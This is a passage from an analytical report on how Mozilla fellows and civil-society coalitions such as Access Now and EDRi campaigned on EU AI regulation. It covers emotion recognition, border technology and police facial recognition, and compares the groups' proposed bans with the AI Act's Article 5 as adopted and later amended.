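The Commission's planned requirements might not have stopped such products. They would have required high-risk systems to be accurate "or at least correctly reflect their level of accuracy", so a supplier might have complied by admitting that its emotion detector was inaccurate. This is a good reason to want a stricter rule than disclosure.

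The scientific argument against emotion recognition may not apply to every system, though. Barrett and her colleagues reviewed what facial movements reveal, and a system that also used speech or context might do better. If researchers found a reliable method, opponents would have to argue from privacy and dignity instead. Access Now had partly allowed for this by proposing a separate ban on emotion recognition in essential services that would apply whether or not the technology worked.

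iBorderCtrl, the EU-funded lie detector for travellers, relied on the similar idea that tiny facial movements reveal lies. Access Now criticised the Commission for refusing to publish an ethics assessment of the project on the ground that it was commercial information. The project included pilots at the Hungarian, Greek and Latvian borders. Jakubowska and Naranjo reported that no real travellers took part in the Greek ones and that the project ended in August 2019, before the fellowships began. iBorderCtrl is therefore good evidence of what the EU was willing to fund, but not of harm to people refused entry.

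Jakubowska and Naranjo counted iBorderCtrl, a lie detector, as mass surveillance, though they conceded that it did not scan passers-by indiscriminately. They included it because it was not aimed at individuals under lawful suspicion and tended to affect marginalised people. This stretches the term a long way. A simpler reason to reject a lie detector is that it lacks scientific support.

### Molnar's interviews

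Molnar examined border technology more widely in *Technological Testing Grounds* (2020), published by EDRi and the Refugee Law Lab. It was the main publication from her fellowship. She and EDRi launched it on 10 November, alongside a report on racism and border technology by Tendayi Achiume, a United Nations special rapporteur. Her cohort's term had ended in July, but EDRi still called her its Mozilla Fellow.

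Molnar based the report on more than 40 conversations with refugees and other people on the move, and on a survey of the technologies that states use before, at and beyond their borders. In the Weizenbaum Institute's *AI and surveillance at the border*, an interview about a later book, she described moving between her role as a lawyer and her training as an anthropologist. Her anthropological training explains why she started from people's own accounts of being scanned, tracked or assessed.

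Molnar found that governments were trying out new systems on people who had little power to object. These included forecasts of people's movements across the Mediterranean and Aegean seas, automated decisions on immigration applications, and risk scores at borders. Governments justified these experiments by the need to manage migration, and treating migration as an emergency protected them from scrutiny. Molnar also asked why states were building tools to catch lying travellers rather than racist border guards, and why they wanted to speed up deportations rather than find wrongly refused applications. She called for high-risk uses to be abolished.

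Molnar complained that the white paper relied on broad categories of risk and paid too little attention to migration. This seems fair. The Commission had mentioned asylum, migration and border controls as possible high-risk areas, but only in a footnote.

EDRi's *Technological testing grounds, border tech is experimenting with people’s lives* quotes Adissu, a young Eritrean living in Brussels without immigration status. He said that border guards hated Black people and that "Their computers hate us too". His words show that he expected the same treatment from a computer as from a guard, but they do not identify a system that treated him worse because he was Black, or show how often that happens.

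Interviews can uncover harms that officials do not record, such as people's fear of registering for help because of what might happen to their fingerprints. They can also show whether people understand what a system does and how to challenge it. But about 40 interviews cannot establish how common a problem is, and without a comparison they cannot show whether software discriminates more than the officials it assists. EDRi's notice also links border technology to drownings in the Mediterranean and forced returns to Libya. Testing that claim would require data on routes, patrols and surveillance as well as testimony.

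The evidence needed to support a ban depends on the reason for it. If testing lie detectors on asylum seekers is wrong in principle, a few well-documented cases are enough. If the objection is that automated decisions are more biased than human ones, supporting it requires error rates, and governments usually hold those.

### Police use, strict conditions and temporary halts

Police forces and interior ministries usually defend facial recognition in public by citing missing children, terrorism and other serious crimes. Suppose someone has kidnapped a child and the police have her photograph. Officers cannot check every face in a large station, but software could do so in seconds and delete the faces that do not match. Most passengers would probably accept that intrusion. An absolute ban would prevent the search even when a life was at stake, which makes this the hardest case for Access Now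 and EDRi.

They reply that the cameras and software would have to be in place before the kidnapping, and would still be there afterwards. Jakubowska and Naranjo warned of "function creep", the gradual extension of a system to new purposes. Their example was communications metadata, which states began collecting in bulk to find terrorists and later used to investigate crimes such as burglary. Stolton reported that Germany already wanted automatic facial recognition at 134 railway stations and 14 airports.

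Some authorities have also described interests that go beyond emergencies. Statewatch, a group that monitors policing and civil liberties in Europe, later quoted German authorities as interested in "biometrics and face recognition", Czech ones in "prediction of crime" and Norwegian ones in "fraud detection in the immigration directorate". These short phrases come from longer plans and do not show that the authorities would ignore safeguards, but a law written for kidnappings would not cover most of the uses they describe. Police Scotland, by contrast, told a parliamentary committee in 2020 that it had no intention of introducing live facial recognition at that stage.

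A middle position is to allow police use under strict conditions, which Jakubowska and Naranjo accepted for targeted surveillance. They wanted a clear, public law, reasonable suspicion that a particular person was involved in a serious crime or threat, independent authorisation, and notice to the people whose data the police had captured. These conditions would need some rewording to cover searches for missing children, who are not suspected of anything.

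The two sides disagreed about what counts as targeted. Police searching a crowd for one person can call the search targeted because they are looking only for that person. EDRi considered such a search untargeted because the software must process the face of everyone who passes. Jakubowska and Naranjo thought existing law was unclear about a similar case, the use of a police watch list at a football match. A law that permitted "targeted" use without defining the term would leave the main dispute to the courts.

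Some in industry thought even the Commission's conditions went too far. The Center for Data Innovation, a research group, called the planned checks on high-risk systems "onerous and counterproductive", according to the European Business Review.

Others preferred a temporary halt. David Kaye, then the UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, had called in 2019 for an immediate moratorium on the sale, transfer and use of surveillance tools. A halt makes sense if governments need time to learn more or to put safeguards in place, but less so if no safeguard would ever be enough, which is why EDRi asked for an "indefinite" ban.

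Mozilla suggested moratoriums as one tool for managing risk, but in announcing its filing, it named no use that it wanted to halt or ban. It said that collecting biometric data carried "significant privacy risks" and that AI systems using such data should comply with the GDPR. It called for an open, evidence-based process in which regulators would also consider less familiar cases such as voice recognition. Although Mozilla thanked Leufer and Molnar for their contributions, its approach was closer to the preference in the Commission's leaked draft than to the position of either fellow's host organization.

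The GDPR's record by then was mixed. Sweden's data protection authority had fined a municipality €20,000 for using facial recognition to monitor school attendance, and the CNIL had opposed the Marseille trial. Both cases involved schools, where it was easy to find a less intrusive way to check who was present. EDRi's list of 15 countries suggests that many other deployments had gone ahead, although it includes Serbia and Switzerland, which are outside the EU.

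## How far the fellows and their coalitions shaped the AI Act

When EDRi and Access Now published their lists of proposed bans in June 2020, the Commission had not committed to banning anything. Article 5 of the AI Act now bans ten AI practices, several of which resemble items on the two lists. The resemblance by itself is weak evidence of influence, because many other people wanted the same bans. Tracing the demands from one document to the next and checking when the law changed helps in judging that influence.

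### From two lists to a coalition

The clearest written traces of the two Brussels fellows are in the footnotes of EDRi's paper of 4 June 2020. Chander, who was on EDRi's staff, cited an article on opacity that Leufer co-wrote, but to support a general point about discrimination rather than a ban. She credited *Bots at the Gate* to the University of Toronto without naming Molnar. The footnotes show that Chander knew the fellows' work, but not that it changed EDRi's position. Twenty-eight organisations also took part in the consultation on her paper.

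On 12 January 2021, EDRi and 61 other groups, including Access Now, wrote to six members of the Commission. In the letter, EDRi's *Civil society call for the introduction of red lines* (2021), they asked for explicit bans on biometric mass surveillance and predictive policing. They were more cautious about migration than EDRi had been the previous June, and would have accepted a moratorium until independent experts had assessed the technology.

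The letter's passage on migration repeats two of Chander's examples, lie detection at borders and voice analysis in English tests, in almost the same words. This wording therefore came from EDRi's staff paper, where Chander had supported it with an article by another migration scholar, Ana Beduschi. Molnar may have contributed to the discussion, but the wording is not evidence that she did. The Refugee Law Lab, which had co-published her fellowship report, signed the letter. The Commission presented its proposal three months later, so officials had probably written much of it when the letter arrived.

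EDRi also coordinated Reclaim Your Face, a public campaign against biometric mass surveillance that began in November 2020, after the cohort's term had ended. The campaigners launched a European citizens' initiative, a petition that the Commission must answer if it gets a million signatures, but they fell far short of that number. In the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Sarah Chander and Ella Jakubowska from EDRi*, Jakubowska recalled that many people had called a ban impossible. She credited EDRi's members and volunteers, and earlier activists, with changing the debate. She was describing her own campaign to a funder, but the law did later include a partial ban.

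The largest joint effort came in November 2021, when 115 organisations published a statement on the Commission's proposal. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first*, ten groups drafted it. Three had links to the fellows: Access Now, EDRi and the Panoptykon Foundation, where Iwańska had worked. Mozilla did not sign this statement or the January letter.

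The drafters suggested changes to the proposal article by article, which made the statement more useful to legislators than the 2020 lists. The full text, in Statewatch's *EU*, calls the risk-based approach "dysfunctional", but most of the suggestions would have repaired rather than replaced it. One would have allowed new practices to be added to the list of bans as technology changed.

### The eight bans compared with the law

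The Commission proposed four bans in April 2021. Two of them, on manipulating people through subliminal techniques and on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age or disability, were not among the eight bans that Access Now wanted in 2020. The other two covered social scoring by public authorities and police use of live remote biometric identification in public. The table compares Access Now's list with the proposal and with Article 5 as the Parliament and Council adopted it.

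| Ban sought in June 2020 | Proposal, April 2021 | Article 5, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate biometric surveillance in public | Partly met: live identification by police, with exceptions | Partly met: a similar ban, plus one on building face databases by untargeted scraping |
| AI as the sole means of deciding access to essential public services | Refused | Refused |
| Inferring emotions or sensitive traits in essential services | Refused | Partly met: emotions at work and in education; some traits inferred from biometric data |
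| Behavioural predictions, as in predictive policing | Refused | Partly met: some predictions that an individual will commit a crime |
| AI at borders or in tests on marginalised groups | Refused | Refused |
| Autonomous lethal weapons and other targeting systems | Refused | Refused |
| General-purpose scoring of citizens | Partly met: public authorities only | Met: private companies too |
| Applications that rest on flawed science | Refused | Partly met: two of the examples, in some settings |

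The ban on scoring comes closest to what Access Now wanted, although it applies only when a score leads to unfair treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated context. It is also a poor example of the fellows' influence, because Chander's footnote for this item cites ethics guidelines that the Commission's own High-Level Expert Group published in April 2019, six months before the fellowships began.

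Campaigners against biometric surveillance won a ban, but it includes the exceptions they had opposed. Police may use live identification to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. One reason for this exception was the kidnapped child, the hardest case for supporters of an absolute ban. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, a law firm's copy of the text, lists two other exceptions, one for imminent threats to life and terrorist attacks and one for suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A court or independent authority must normally approve the search.

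The ban does not cover companies, which remain subject to the GDPR, or police who search recorded footage afterwards. Verdict reported that two European Parliament committees voted in May 2023 for a stricter version, which would have banned live identification in public places and allowed later identification only for prosecuting serious crimes. National governments wanted wider police powers, and the exceptions for live identification returned in the final negotiations.

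The rules on emotion recognition changed more. The Commission had mainly proposed that people be told about it, but the final law bans it at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The law's preamble cites "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of such systems, an argument Access Now also made. However, Access Now had asked for a ban in essential services, including policing, social security and education, and of these the law's ban covers only education.

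Article 5 also bans software that infers certain traits from biometric data. The summary *Prohibited AI Practices* lists race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life and sexual orientation. Access Now had named race, gender and disability as examples, but the list does not include gender or disability.

The ban on predictive policing is also narrow. According to INNOQ's *Prohibited AI Practices*, an annotated copy of the law, the ban applies to predictions "based solely on profiling". A police force may still use software to forecast which neighbourhoods will have the most burglaries. The signatories of the January 2021 letter had objected to predicting where crimes would happen as well as who would commit them. Police may also use software to support an officer's assessment of facts linked to a crime.

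Migration, the area Molnar had researched, was the campaigners' clearest defeat. The law treats many border and asylum systems as high-risk but does not ban them as a group. Article 5 stops employers from using cameras to guess whether workers are angry, but it does not stop border guards from using a lie detector like iBorderCtrl on asylum seekers. In 2021 the coalition narrowed its 2020 request to profiling and risk assessments that restricted the right to asylum or made procedures unfair, but legislators refused that too.

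The refusal on weapons was different because military systems were outside the law's scope from the start. *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025), an academic analysis, distinguishes between absolute and relative prohibitions in Article 5 and finds that Article 5 restricts relatively little. This distinction fits the comparison above, in which most of the campaigners' successes came with conditions.

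### Impact assessments, registers and explanations

Access Now had wanted a human rights impact assessment for every AI system. By November 2021 the coalition was asking for one from every organisation that used a high-risk system, and wanted only to encourage preliminary assessments elsewhere. The final law is narrower still. It requires assessments mainly from public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. Many private employers that use high-risk recruitment software would not have to carry one out.

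The law also only partly met the demand for public registers. Access Now and AlgorithmWatch had asked for registers of all AI systems in the public sector. The law created an EU database of high-risk systems, where public bodies must also register their use of such systems. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public cannot see, which hides many of the systems that most concerned Molnar and EDRi.

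A company may also decide that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk and so is exempt from the main duties. This resembles the GDPR loophole that Access Now warned about in 2020. The company must document its reasoning and register the system, so it does not have the "full discretion" that Chander told the European AI & Society Fund she was fighting.

The AI Act's right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk systems may also be linked to a fellow. Iwańska argued in 2020 that people should be able to understand the reasoning behind a decision that affects them. The coalition repeated the demand in 2021, with Panoptykon among the drafters. The Commission's proposal had no such right. But the GDPR already contained related rights, and lawyers had argued about explanations of automated decisions for years.

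### Article 5 in late 2026

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify its digital laws. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left the eight bans of 2024 unchanged and added two. The first covers AI that generates or manipulates realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. The second covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material. Both took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Companies that break them risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) that the lower figure applies to small and medium-sized firms.

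Neither ban was on the 2020 lists, and they work differently from the red lines Access Now wanted, which were for problems that no safeguard could solve. Under the new rules, the maker of a general image generator breaks the law only if abusive images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the maker has not taken adequate precautions. A company that builds an app specifically to undress people cannot use this defence.

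The omnibus matters more for the systems that legislators declined to ban. It postponed the main duties for high-risk systems in areas such as migration and social benefits from August 2026 to December 2027. One of these duties is to carry out an impact assessment, and organisations may now reuse parts of their GDPR assessment for it. Public authorities that already use such systems have until August 2030, ten years after the fellowships ended. The omnibus also shortened the registration form for systems that companies exempt from the high-risk rules, but kept the duty to register. According to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026), the amendments maintain the law's risk-based approach.

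### Leufer and Kaltheuner after their fellowships

The best case for a fellow's influence is Leufer's work after his fellowship, when he joined Access Now's staff and led its work on the AI Act while the Parliament and Council were amending the proposal. Most of the successes in the table came in those years. In the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Fanny Hidvegi, Access Now*, Hidvegi, his main contact during the fellowship, said Access Now was "lucky to have this file in Daniel Leufer's hands". This is praise from his employer and former host, published by a funder. It is good evidence that he led this work, but much weaker evidence that he changed the law.

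Hidvegi gave most of the credit to the coalition and called its work with EDRi, AlgorithmWatch, the European Disability Forum and others the biggest win overall. When pressed to choose a win in the law itself, she named the principle that the EU would ban some uses of AI. She also said the risk-based approach fell short of Access Now's original expectations.

Mozilla might deserve some credit for Leufer's later work, because it paid for the ten months in which he learned the subject and his host got to know him. How much credit it deserves depends on what Access Now would have done without him. Access Now was already expanding its AI work before he arrived and might well have hired somebody else, though nobody can test whether that person would have been less effective.

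Kaltheuner later worked for the European AI Fund (now the European AI & Society Fund), which finances civil-society organisations, and advised the Commission. A funder can decide which organisations have the staff to follow a long negotiation, and an adviser can speak to officials directly. But neither role links her to a particular provision, and many campaigners shared her objection that risk differs between groups of people.

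### Other explanations for the bans

Access Now could reach the Commission without Mozilla because Hidvegi sat on the High-Level Expert Group. The group had raised concerns about citizen scoring, biometric identification and autonomous weapons before Leufer arrived. If Access Now's views reached officials early, she is at least as likely as Leufer to have conveyed them.

The Commission received 1,215 responses to the consultation, including 352 from businesses and their associations and 160 from civil society. According to its summary, 28 percent of respondents supported a general ban on remote biometric identification in public spaces. Access Now and EDRi were two of many respondents, although their detailed submissions may have carried more weight than a completed questionnaire. Academic comparisons of the submissions can show what each group wanted, but not whose arguments persuaded the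 officials.

Data protection authorities had more formal standing than campaigners. In June 2021 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor called for a general ban on recognising people's features in public spaces and a ban on most emotion recognition. Legislators have to take an official opinion from these bodies more seriously than an open letter, even if campaigners helped to put the subject on the agenda. *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the bans on police use of biometric identification, biometric categorisation and individual risk assessment rest on the EU treaty's data protection article. The authorities had particular expertise in these questions.

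Members of the Parliament also had their own views. The January 2021 letter quoted the Parliament's earlier warning that predictive policing could lead to "grave misuse", so the campaigners were partly borrowing from the legislators on this point. The Parliament also pushed for the ban on untargeted scraping of facial images, which appears in neither the 2020 lists nor the November 2021 statement. By the time its committees voted in May 2023, several data protection authorities had fined Clearview AI, an American company that had built a database of facial images scraped in this way.

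Campaigners also faced powerful opponents. Statewatch reported in November 2021 that interior ministries wanted to let private companies run biometric identification systems for the police. Hidvegi described her Brussels team as tiny compared with the number of people working on the same issues for companies and governments. This opposition could make the partial bans a more impressive result for the coalition, but the bans could equally have survived because the Parliament and data protection authorities supported them.

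### Mozilla's evaluation of its fellowships

Mozilla's evaluation of what the programme had achieved came out in October 2021, six months after the Commission's proposal. It drew on 84 responses to three surveys and 47 anonymous interviews with fellows, award winners, staff, funders and others (Byrd and Rankin, 2021, *Executive Summary*). The evaluators found the programme's main effects, such as changes in public debate, "hard to measure". They also found that inconsistent record-keeping had made it harder for Mozilla to use what it knew about its fellows.

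Byrd and Rankin's *External Impact of F&A* (2021) looks for effects on individual careers, host organisations and wider movements, but acknowledges the difficulty of isolating Mozilla's contribution "when there are so many players". Its leading example is Paola Villareal, a 2015 fellow who mapped police activity in Boston for the American Civil Liberties Union. The report credits her work with helping lawyers overturn the convictions of 22,000 people. That claim is easier to check than one about the AI Act, because the link between her tool and a court case is more direct than the link between a fellow's work and a law that hundreds of organisations tried to change.

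The evaluation's featured examples do not include the Brussels work on AI. Amba Kak, who co-wrote the AI Now Institute's comments on the white paper, appears as a success story, but she was a fellow in 2017. An unnamed fellow who co-founded the Conscious Advertising Network, probably Kingaby, says her fellowship report shaped that group's direction. Another fellow describes work on EU rules about terrorist content online. The omission of Leufer and Molnar is only weak evidence against their influence, because the evaluation stopped at mid-2020, before the Parliament and Council had agreed on the law.

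The evaluators had little obvious reason to play down this work. Mozilla published their findings, and Simply Secure, the design non-profit that ran the surveys, had signed the January 2021 letter on red lines. Simply Secure reported in the Mozilla Foundation's *Host Organizations* (2021) that some hosts, which it did not name, had treated fellows as full staff members and left them little time for their own projects. If Access Now or EDRi did this, the fellows may have contributed more to their hosts' papers than the credits suggest, and their own projects would be a poor guide to what they did.
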